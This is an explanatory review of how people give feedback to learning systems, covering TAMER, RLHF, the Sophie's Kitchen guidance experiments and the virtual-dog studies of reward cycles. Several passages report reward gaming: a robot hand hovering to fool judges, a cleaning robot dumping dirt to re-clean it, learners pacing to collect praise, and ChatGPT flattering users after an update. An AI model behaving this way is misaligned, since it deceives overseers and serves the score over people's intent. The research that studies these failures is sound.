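# Separate channels for evaluation, advice and correction in human oversight of AI

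## How people steer a learning machine

Human feedback in machine learning is any signal that a person gives a learning system to change its behaviour. It can be a press of a reward button, a rating, an instruction, a demonstration of the task or a command to stop. Some systems have a separate input for each kind of signal, but many have a single button that people press for all of them.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to tidy a folder of holiday photographs. The assistant reports that it has sorted the pictures by date and is now deleting duplicates, and he presses the thumbs-down button. He may mean that sorting by date was wrong. He may be fine with it for this folder but want the next one sorted by place. Or he may have just seen the word "deleting" and want the assistant to stop.

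If he was judging the sorting, the assistant should rate sorting by date lower for folders like this one, but the thumbs-down doesn't indicate what it should do instead. If he was thinking of next time, the assistant should become more likely to sort by place, though the thumbs-down doesn't indicate that either. If he wanted a halt, the assistant should stop deleting at once, and its habits may not need to change at all. A system that treats every thumbs-down as a judgment of finished work will rate sorting by date lower and keep deleting.

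Feedback from real users is similarly hard to interpret. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback, most often through a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. When the researchers tested a prototype on 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether a thumb judged the text just generated or the whole feature. Some of those who had to report something harmful ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. Providing a second button was not enough to prevent confusion, since some participants were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

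Typed replies can give just as little detail. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4 percent of which contain any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". Such signals can still reach the model. Frik and colleagues recount that after a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the causes.

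A channel is a means of input that the learner always interprets in one fixed way. People overload a channel when they use it to send several kinds of message, all of which the learner reads as one kind.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state *s*. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and the dirt around it. The agent takes an action *a*, such as moving left, and receives a reward *r*, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over the long run.

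Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the total. With γ at 0.5 it adds 2.5, and with γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

Q-learning is one standard method, and Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set it out in the form that most work on human teachers assumes. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every pair of state and action: how much discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it revises that estimate:

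Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". Here *r* is the reward just received, and *s*′ is the state the action led to. Max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions *a*′ available in that state. The bracket is the gap between the estimate based on this step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes takes a random one, because it cannot learn about actions it never tries.

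When a person supplies the reward, an agent can raise its estimate of an action the person disliked. For example, an agent's old estimate for an action is 2, its best estimate in the next state is 4, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The person dislikes the action and presses a button worth −1. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 0.6, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3. The estimate rose because the action led to a promising state. This update is right if the person meant the press as one reward in a long sum, but wrong if they had already considered where the action would lead and were rejecting it as a whole.

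### Where the person comes in

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a way around this, and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) developed it further. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, assumes that an attentive trainer weighs an action's long-term effects before pressing a button, so each press directly labels what the agent has just done. The agent has no other reward. It builds a model that predicts how the trainer would respond to each action in each state, and takes the action for which it predicts the most approval. When the trainer presses a button, the agent compares the press with its prediction and adjusts the model. It leaves the model unchanged when the trainer does nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone also described how to convert an ordinary learner to this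 approach by setting γ to 0 and replacing the reward with the human signal. In the example above, the same press now lowers the estimate from 2 to 0.5.

Human feedback helped TAMER agents learn quickly in two tasks, but in Tetris the best programs trained without it eventually did far better. Nine people trained the agents to play Tetris, using one key for good play and another for bad. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while a comparable learner without a human trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50. The best programs that searched through whole policies learned almost nothing in their first hundred games or more, but cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, agents trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned autonomous learner for the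 first five attempts and about equally well after that.

Knox and Stone warned trainers not to reward an action that they anticipated but that had not happened yet. Earlier experiments in a simulated kitchen had found that people do use rewards this way. If the agent never made the move a trainer wanted, Knox and Stone suggested punishing it more often until it did, then rewarding it heavily. Trainers had no way to give advice such as "put it on the left", so they had to punish other moves and wait for the right one.

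A learning system can misinterpret even simple approval or disapproval. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems that interpret such feedback differently. Some treat a trainer's button press as an ordinary reward, while TAMER treats it as a judgment of the action's long-term value. COACH, a later method, treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, on the grounds that people praise an improvement warmly and stop once it becomes routine. In tests with artificial feedback, whether these methods settled on good behaviour depended critically on whether the feedback fit the assumed interpretation. Agents can also misinterpret silence. In one experiment, researchers told some trainers that the agent would treat their silence as approval and others that it would treat it as disapproval.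 The agent did well only when it interpreted silence the way its trainer had been told it would.

A person can also intervene at other points in the learning loop. An adviser tells the agent what to do next. In a Q-learner, this advice can influence the choice of action without changing the value estimates until the result comes in. A demonstrator performs the task while the agent records the action taken in each state and learns to copy it, though small errors can lead the agent into states the demonstrator never visited. A corrector waits until the agent has acted, then tells it what it should have done. A correction is both a judgment of the action and an instruction, and the agent has to apply it to the state in which it acted, which may differ from its current state.

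People can also stop the machine, by veto or takeover. A person who vetoes an action blocks it before it takes effect, without necessarily naming a better one. In a takeover, the person takes control for a while, which both stops the machine and corrects it. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which people block catastrophic actions and the learner treats each block as a negative evaluation of the action.

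The reward button can still be a good choice. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer often knows the agent did badly without knowing exactly why, and so has no advice to give. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter cannot demonstrate how to do it, but can still see whether a flight went well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applied the idea to large systems, using comparisons instead of button presses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The system uses the answers to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how good any piece of behaviour is. It assumes that people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the model gives one clip a total of 2 and the other a total of 1, it predicts that people will choose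 the first about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score well on the reward model, so people need to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent does. For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train the model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Lambert counts TAMER among the first approaches of this kind. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. RLHF still shares TAMER's limitation, because a comparison shows which answer a person preferred but not why.

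### What researchers call these messages

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by what the person intends. Evaluative feedback assesses behaviour, as when the owner of a household robot says it cleaned the furniture badly. Instructive feedback communicates what to do ("use a different cleaner") and covers advice, demonstrations and corrections. Descriptive feedback supplies a rule or other background, for instance that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner. The paper adds a category for unintentional signals, such as a grimace.

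Metz and colleagues regard this list as exhaustive, but a command to stop fits it awkwardly. In one of their examples of feedback that people volunteer, a robot's owner tells it to stop what it is doing and vacuum first. Classified by intent, the command to vacuum is clearly an instruction. The command to stop could count as one too, except that it has to take effect immediately, whatever the robot learns from it later. Sorting messages by kind also does not by itself keep them separate inside the learner, because the scheme ends by translating what the person said into a behaviour and a number for how good it is. An instruction is entered as behaviour of high value.

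Researchers use these terms inconsistently, as Najar and Chetouani document. They use "advice" for anything a teacher communicates without performing the task, including verdicts and corrections. Knox and Stone use it only for suggesting an action to take when some condition holds. "Guidance" can mean narrowing the agent's next choice to a few actions, but Zhang and colleagues also use it for verdicts and preferences. "Critique" often means a bare judgement of good or bad, while in work on language models it usually means written text that explains what is wrong or right with an output. The narrow senses are more useful for telling the channels apart. Evaluation judges past behaviour, advice concerns what to do next, correction shows what the machine should have done, and a written critique gives reasons.

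### Learning speed and fidelity to intent

In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that involving a person helps an agent learn better and faster and lets the user decide what counts as correct. These benefits need separate measures. Learning speed is how many trials, actions, sessions or minutes of human effort the learner needs to reach a set standard. Fidelity to intent is how closely the learned behaviour matches what the person wanted, as distinct from the score the system was built to maximise. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) make much the same distinction between "aptness" and "alignment".

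Their example of the two diverging is a robot that earns reward for cleaning. Suppose it gets one point for each dirty patch it cleans, and the room has twelve. One robot takes fifty trials to learn to clean the room and stop, which earns it twelve points. Another learns within ten trials that it can tip out its dustbin and clean up the dirt again, and it collects sixty points. The second robot learned faster and scored higher, but it left the floor dirty.

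OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip. With the same comparison method, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human judges approved because it appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this case by adding visual cues for depth, which gave the judges better evidence but left the feedback channel unchanged.

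Speed depends on whether one counts the person's time or the machine's. The backflip took under an hour of human attention but about 70 hours of simulated practice, which is easy to run in a simulator but could be ruinous on a real machine. Fidelity is harder to measure, and many experimenters avoid the problem by telling people what goal to teach. Knox and Stone asked their trainers to aim for the highest game score and then graded the agents by that score. Their results are good evidence about speed, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would have learned a goal the trainer chose. OpenAI came closer to testing this with the racing game Enduro, where researchers trained an agent to stay level with the other cars even though the score rewards overtaking.

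## Sophie's Kitchen and the added guidance channel

Sophie's Kitchen, the simulated kitchen in which people had rewarded actions too early, was a computer game from the MIT Media Lab. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) used it to study how untrained people reward and punish a learning agent. Earlier researchers had mostly added human rewards to an existing algorithm and assumed that people would give them as the algorithm required. *Teachable robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) describes the work as a test of that assumption. Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a single reward channel, found that many used it to tell the agent what to do next, and built a second channel for this guidance.

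### The game

The player has to teach Sophie, a cartoon robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object in its hand on another one. Sophie must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The state covers where Sophie and every object are and what the bowl and tray contain. There are about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

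If Sophie puts the eggs or the spoon in the oven, Sophie receives a reward of −1 and the kitchen resets. Every state short of the goal carries a reward of −0.04, which favours short recipes. Sophie automatically receives a positive reward for finishing the cake. Any other reward has to come from the player.

Sophie uses ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The player drags the mouse up to make a green bar or down to make a red one, and releases the button to send a reward from −1 to +1. Sophie keeps moving while the player does this. If the player sends several rewards during one step, only the last one counts.

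Players could also start the drag on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The program recorded which object they clicked but treated the reward like any other. The researchers had added these object-specific rewards only to find out what people would try to communicate.

Eighteen people played the first version. They came from the campus community and rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. The instructions gave them the recipe and explained that they could send Sophie feedback but could not tell it what to do. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and their pay depended partly on how well Sophie then baked alone. All but one of them succeeded.

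### Rewarding what had not happened yet

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that, for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had just used. Most should have if the players were using these rewards to judge her past actions. In interviews, many players said they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use next or what to leave alone. Others said they had never understood what the object rewards did.

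Some of the mismatched clicks could have come from confusion, so the researchers looked for a situation with only one sensible interpretation. Suppose Sophie is facing an empty bowl on the shelf, and the player gives the bowl a positive reward. This can hardly be praise, because the bowl starts out there empty and no useful step in the recipe puts it back. The player must want Sophie to pick it up. The same goes for the empty tray. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind, which Thomaz and colleagues call anticipatory rewards. Researchers had long studied rewards that arrive some time after an action, but standard reinforcement learning did not account for rewards that come before it.

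The figure of 15 counts everyone who did this, however rarely, though well over half of the players gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way. All of this evidence comes from object rewards, and clicking on an object is much like pointing at it. The instructions explained the click as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". Some players may have started guiding Sophie because the game let them click on things. They might have done it less with only a plain slider, but the researchers could not have counted it, because a plain reward doesn't show what the player had in mind.

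### Praise, and changes of strategy

On average, 69.8 percent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so Sophie's improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, and some did say in interviews that they thought praise would teach it better. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. When a Q-learner receives −1, it lowers one number and continues, so the player sees no difference until the agent returns to the same state.

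The researchers could not separate these explanations. If players were encouraging Sophie, they were using the reward channel for another purpose besides evaluation. A reward of +0.5 meant as "keep trying" raises the estimate for whatever Sophie has just done, even if that was a mistake. The researchers planned a later version of the game with a separate way to encourage Sophie.

Players also changed how they taught. The number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 over the whole session and rose through the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to lose interest and give fewer rewards over time. Players said they gave more once they realised the rewards were working. This often took a while, because Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps after failing and starting again. Q-learning would have benefited more from early rewards.

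By contrast, many players tried object rewards at first and then stopped, saying that they "did not seem to be working". They were right, because clicking on an object did not affect what Sophie learned. So people can discover how a channel works by using it, and practice may reduce some kinds of overloading. But a player who has stopped clicking on the bowl may still send a plain positive reward when Sophie turns towards it, and in the game's records that reward looks the same as praise for turning.

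### How an early reward goes wrong

Suppose training has just begun and all of Sophie's estimates are 0. Sophie is at the shelf, holding the spoon, and puts it back. The player wants the bowl next, so they click on it and send +1. The program credits this reward to the last action, which was putting down the spoon. Leaving out the step cost of 0.04, the new estimate for that action is:

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

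The estimate for picking up the bowl is still 0. If Sophie happens to pick up the spoon again, it gets no reward but reaches a state where the best action is worth 0.3. The estimate for picking up the spoon rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.0675. That is higher than the estimate for picking up the bowl, and once Sophie has the spoon, its highest estimate is for putting it down. The player asked for the bowl but has taught Sophie to pick up the spoon and put it down again. The step cost makes both numbers slightly smaller but doesn't change the outcome.

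A player who repeats the request makes things worse. Another +1 on the bowl, sent just after Sophie has put the spoon down again, raises the estimate for putting it down from 0.3 to about 0.53. A −1 then would lower the estimate to about −0.07 and break the loop, but the player would have to realise that an earlier reward had caused it. Setting the discount factor to 0, as TAMER does, would stop the value from spreading to picking up the spoon, but the first 0.3 would still go to the wrong action.

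Nobody measured how often this happened in the real games. Seventeen of the 18 players succeeded, so misplaced rewards didn't make the task impossible, but they may well have made it slower.

### A second mouse button

Thomaz concluded that players wanted to influence which action Sophie chose, while the reward channel could only change Sophie's estimates after it had acted. She removed the object rewards and used the right mouse button for guidance. Each step of the new game works like this:

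1. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before acting.
2. During the pause, the player can right-click on an object that Sophie is facing, which draws a yellow square around it.
3. If the player has marked an object, Sophie chooses at random among the actions that involve it. Otherwise it chooses according to its estimates, as before.
4. Sophie carries out the action, and the player has a moment to send a reward with the left button.
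5. The program uses that reward to update the estimate for the action.

A right-click never changes an estimate directly. In the example above, the player would right-click the bowl and Sophie would pick it up. A reward of +1 would then raise the estimate for picking up the bowl to 0.3, and the estimate for the spoon would stay at 0.

This guidance is less precise than an order because it specifies an object but no action. If Sophie is at the table holding the flour and the player marks the flour, Sophie may tip it into the bowl or just put it down. Players also can't use guidance to make Sophie turn towards the oven, because it works only on objects.

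### What guidance changed

Thomaz tested the new channel herself before other people used it. She trained 20 agents on a simplified task that left out the stirring, ten with rewards alone and ten with both rewards and guidance. She gave every agent exactly one reward after each action, and in the guidance condition she also marked the right object at every opportunity.

| Average per agent, expert trainer | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Change |
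|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | −30% |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | −39% |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | −48% |
| Failed trials before first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | −45% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | −40% |

The guided agents learned faster because Thomaz gave them more information. The gains cannot have come from ending the overloading, because she knew how the algorithm worked and used rewards only to judge past actions, with or without guidance.

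She then compared 11 new players, who had both channels, with 17 earlier players, who had only rewards. None were experts, and both groups taught the full task.

| Average per agent, ordinary players | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | −49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | −55% |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | −38% |
| Failed trials before first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | −41% |
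| Different states visited | 124.4 | 62.7 | −50% |

Guided agents also spent 72.4 percent of their time in useful states, compared with 60.3 percent for unguided agents. Thomaz counted a state as useful if it lay on a route to the cake no more than a quarter longer than the shortest route.

Failures fell proportionally less than trials did, so a larger share of the guided trials failed, about 81 percent against 66 percent. The difference seems to come from the trials after the first success, since almost all the failures in both groups came before it. Subtracting failures from trials gives about ten successful trials per player without guidance and about three with it, so roughly half of the reduction in trials came from guided players baking fewer successful cakes before they finished. Their agents may have needed less practice, but players decided for themselves when Sophie was ready, so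 the guided players may also have been confident sooner.

### Did separating the messages help?

The results are good evidence that people with no special training can use a guidance channel and that their agents then learn in fewer steps, but much weaker evidence that this improvement came from keeping guidance and evaluation separate.

Thomaz did not assign the players to the two groups at random, which complicates the comparison. The guided players came later and, according to the appendix of her thesis, read different instructions. The new text told players to give feedback "after Sophie does an action", while the original text didn't specify when. That instruction alone could have prevented some anticipatory rewards. The guided players also had no object rewards to puzzle over, and they had a 1.5-second pause to think before every action.

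The larger difficulty is that the second channel both separated guidance from evaluation and gave Sophie information it had never been able to use. The expert's results show that the extra information is enough to produce large gains by itself. Measured in trials, ordinary players gained 49 percent and the expert gained 30 percent. The difference might reflect the benefit of separation, but it might equally reflect the longer task or the differences between the groups.

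A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same two buttons, so that all players could express the same things, and randomly vary how the learner uses a right-click. For half of the players, a right-click would limit Sophie's next choice. For the rest, the program would add it to the reward for her last action. It would also help to know whether people with a guidance button stop sending anticipatory rewards, but Thomaz could not repeat the empty-bowl test because it depended on the object rewards she had removed.

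As with TAMER, the researchers chose the goal, and they measured fidelity only by whether Sophie baked the cake. The score did not reflect whether Sophie had learned a person's other preferences, such as adding the eggs before the flour or putting the spoon back on the shelf afterwards.

### Undoing the last action

Thomaz also tried keeping a single reward channel and giving punishment two meanings. She reasoned that people use a negative reward to mean that the last action was bad, but often also that Sophie should now put things right. In the standard game, Sophie lowered its estimate and then chose its next action as usual. In the new version, it lowered the estimate and, if the reward was below −0.25, immediately reversed the action where it could. If it had picked something up, it put it down, and if it had turned left, it turned right. It could not reverse using one object on another,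 such as adding eggs to a bowl.

This experiment ran online with 97 players, and this time Thomaz assigned them to versions at random. The task was shorter, with no bowl or spoon, so Sophie mixed the ingredients in the tray. With the undo response, failed trials fell from 6.9 to 4.4 on average, and Sophie baked its first cake after 165 actions instead of 209. Total actions fell from 256 to 224, but chance could explain that difference.

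Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the guidance comparison, but it doesn't establish that players meant "undo that" when they punished Sophie. An agent that reverses its last action whenever someone punishes it may have fewer accidents whatever the person meant. Always treating punishment as both negative feedback and a request to undo can also cause mistakes. For example, if Sophie has correctly turned to the shelf and the player sends −1 to warn it off the eggs, Sophie turns away again and learns that turning to the shelf was wrong.

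### Showing what Sophie might do next

Guidance is most useful when none of Sophie's possible actions has a clearly higher estimate than the rest, but players can't see the estimates. Thomaz therefore made Sophie look at objects before acting, spending one second on the object involved in each action whose estimate was tied or nearly tied for best. The longer Sophie looked around, the more equally good options it had.

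In another online experiment, Thomaz compared players who saw this behaviour with players who had guidance but no gaze. Without gaze, 36 percent of guidance came when Sophie had three or more options to choose between. With gaze, 48 percent did. The share that came when Sophie had three options or fewer fell from 85 to 79 percent. (Steps with exactly three options count in both categories, so the figures add up to more than 100.)

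Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people give guidance when Sophie needed it, but part of the effect may come from timing. Each extra option added a second of looking, so players had more time to click when Sophie was uncertain. Without gaze, the pause was always the same length. A comparison in which Sophie paused longer when uncertain, but without gaze, would have shown how much the gaze itself contributed.

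### A rebuilt kitchen

More than a decade after the first study, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* and got a very different result. Their version combined rewards, guidance, gaze and undo. Forty people each trained Sophie in three sessions, with up to 25 minutes of training in each. Only five of them (12.5 percent) taught it to bake the whole cake.

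The new players knew less about machine learning, rating their familiarity at 1.8 out of 5. Senft and colleagues think the main problem was that people did not reward correct actions consistently. Missed rewards did more harm in their version, which they built without the original source code, because they deliberately used a learning rule that does not pass value back from later states to earlier ones. In ordinary Q-learning, a finished cake gradually raises the estimates for the steps that led to it, even if the player forgot to reward some of them. In the rebuilt game, an unrewarded correct step brought only the penalty of 0.04, so it looked slightly bad. The low success rate is therefore not a fair measure of Thomaz's version, but it does show that a guidance channel can't make up for missing evaluations when the learner depends on them.

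The same 40 people also used a system in which they didn't have to give rewards. Sophie looked at the object or place it was about to use and waited two seconds. The player could do nothing, which let the action go ahead, or right-click on something else to make Sophie use that instead. The program gave a reward of 0.25 to every action the player let pass and 0.5 to every action the player chose. More than half of the players taught the whole task in their last session with this system, and they reported a lower workload. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred it, and about half of all the players gave control, or being able to tell the robot what to do, as a reason. Ten still found the version with rewards and guidance more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself.

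This comparison also changed several things at once. Players of the second system could direct every action, including turning, and the program evaluated each step for them. One of the researchers, following the best possible strategy, taught Sophie to bake the cake in all five attempts with each system. This took 4.5 minutes on average with rewards and guidance, with about three failures along the way, compared with 36 seconds and no failures with the second system.

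## Virtual dogs and rewards used as messages

Thomaz's guidance button gave people a separate way to say what should come next, but Sophie still used rewards as Q-learning does, to find the behaviour that would earn the most reward. That works only if people give rewards with such a learner in mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people do this by having them train virtual dogs. Most people gave rewards that a reward-maximising dog could exploit, and kept giving them even when the dog did so.

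### Two ways to interpret a reward

Ho and colleagues start with a two-year-old who uses the toilet for the first time and gets candy from his parents. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents gave him candy for it.

The researchers turned these into two hypotheses about teachers. Under the first, "evaluative feedback as reinforcement", a reward is a quantity for the learner to maximise, so the teacher has to make the desired behaviour earn the most reward. Under the second, "evaluative feedback as communication", a reward is a sign that an action was correct, and the teacher expects the learner to work out the lesson. The hypotheses make the same prediction for a single action, since the child goes back to the toilet either way, but their predictions can differ when a task takes several steps.

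The researchers then defined a learner to suit each kind of teacher. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as ordinary reward, as Sophie did. The action-signalling learner considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and uses Bayes' rule to update how probable each one is:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

π* is a candidate for the teacher's target policy, *h* is the history so far, and P(π*) is the probability the learner first gave that candidate. Each further term is the probability that the teacher would give feedback *f* for action *a* in state *s* if π* were the target. In the live experiments, feedback ranged from −1 to +1, and this term was 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) when the action agreed with the candidate policy and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) when it did not.

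Suppose a dog has two possible moves and considers them equally likely to be correct. It makes one and gets mild praise, worth 0.5, which makes it 73 percent sure that the move was correct. A second round of praise raises this to 88 percent, while feedback of 0 would leave it unchanged. More praise makes the dog more certain, but the dog has no reason to go back and earn praise for its own sake.

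### Positive reward cycles

An example with invented numbers shows how the reward-maximising dog goes wrong. The dog is two steps from the house. Its owner gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the dog's discount factor is 0.9. If it walks straight in, it earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the session ends.

If the dog steps forward and then back, it earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and ends up where it started, so it can repeat the loop. Each loop begins two steps later than the one before, so it counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much. Pacing back and forth forever is therefore worth 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9, which is more than the dog would earn by entering the house.

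Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle as a route that returns to its starting point, departs from the target behaviour and earns the learner more than the target behaviour would. They prove that a teacher whose feedback follows a fixed pattern containing such a cycle cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximising learner, because the learner ends up with whichever policy earns the most, and that is not the target policy.

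The owner in the illustration could break the cycle by making the punishment for a step back larger than about 0.71, or by cutting the praise for the first step to below about 0.77. A less patient dog, with a discount factor below about 0.82, would also go in, because entering the house would then bring more discounted reward than repeating the cycle. TAMER's discount factor of 0 removes these cycles, but Ho and colleagues point out that a learner that considers only immediate reward can't usefully generalise to future actions.

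Each button press in this example is an honest judgment of the step the dog has just taken, positive for a step forward and negative for a step back, so the reward channel is not overloaded. The dog would keep pacing even with a separate button for advice, because the mistake is in how the dog uses the judgments. Designers who separate the channels therefore still have to decide how the learner should interpret a judgment.

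### Judging isolated steps

To test whether real teachers create such cycles, Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the remaining four tiles were garden. The dog had to get from the bottom left to the house without entering the garden, which meant going up twice and then right twice. Participants gave feedback on a slider marked with a mild electric shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) and treats (1).

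In the first experiment, 39 online participants each judged 24 single steps, which covered every possible move and were each taken by a different dog. The researchers then worked out what a dog would earn by walking in circles. They had predicted one loop, which goes up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to the start. Someone who rewards correct steps and punishes incorrect ones will punish the two steps into the garden but reward the other four, including the one that leaves it. This loop earned the dog +1.20 on average.

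That sum assumes that a shock exactly cancels out a treat, which the participants may not have believed, so the researchers also asked them what a dog would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive cycle.

Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, much as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal, so they probably understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Ho, Littman and colleagues first published this experiment in 2015, in *Teaching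 with Rewards and Punishments*, and found just one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

Treats and shocks are typical incentives, while praise and scolding are typical messages, so putting both on one slider might have confused people. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only verbal feedback. Thirty-six of 40 people created positive cycles with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one, so people apparently used biscuits as messages too.

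### A dog that improves

A teacher might start with generous praise and withdraw it as the dog learns, which would eventually remove the cycle. In the second set of experiments, each participant taught one dog over several "game days". The dog's behaviour was scripted to improve regardless of what the participant did, but nobody seems to have noticed, and participants rated its responsiveness 3.45 out of 5 on average.

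In the first version, with 37 participants, the dog performed perfectly on days 6 and 7 and walked the six-step loop on day 8. The loop still earned +0.67 on average. Participants had only slightly reduced their praise for correct steps along the path.

The second version gave 41 participants a longer run of success, with perfect performance from day 5 to day 11 and the loop on day 12. This time the loop earned +0.19, not significantly different from zero, while individual steps along the path still earned about 0.43.

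This result supports the communication hypothesis less strongly than the others do. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops could still have given the dog a net reward, and that a teacher trying to remove the cycle could easily have made its total reward negative. But the simple action-signalling model doesn't explain why praise fell steadily, because in that model a correct step is as correct on day 12 as on day 2.

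### Training dogs that really learn

The third set consisted of three experiments with dogs that learned from the feedback. Each had 180 participants, divided equally among six learning algorithms. Two were action-signalling learners. One initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, and the other considered only the 398 that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself. The other four algorithms maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two knew the map and could plan ahead. Within each pair, one started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones.

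Participants trained their dog for ten days of up to ten steps each, using five buttons instead of the slider. In the first experiment, the dog made a random move 20 percent of the time, and in the second it never did. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Before involving people, the researchers used simulated teachers to check that every algorithm could learn the task. All six learned it from a teacher that rewarded only the final step into the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. When the teacher rewarded every correct step instead, it was mainly the action-signalling learners that succeeded.

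Human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. They taught all the algorithms to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth, collecting praise. A day counted as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps, and in all three experiments the action-signalling learners succeeded significantly more often.

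The learners that could plan ahead did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the cycles. Learners that were better at maximising reward tended to be worse at learning what the teacher wanted. The experiments therefore measure fidelity to the teacher's intent more directly than the early work with Tetris did.

Teachers did not adapt when a dog exploited them. In three experiments, Ho and colleagues found no sharper drop in praise for the steps along the path among people with reward-maximising dogs. In the first experiment, people gave slightly more praise to the dogs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. In the second, people with reward-maximising dogs gave more praise for the later steps on the path than people with action-signalling dogs did.

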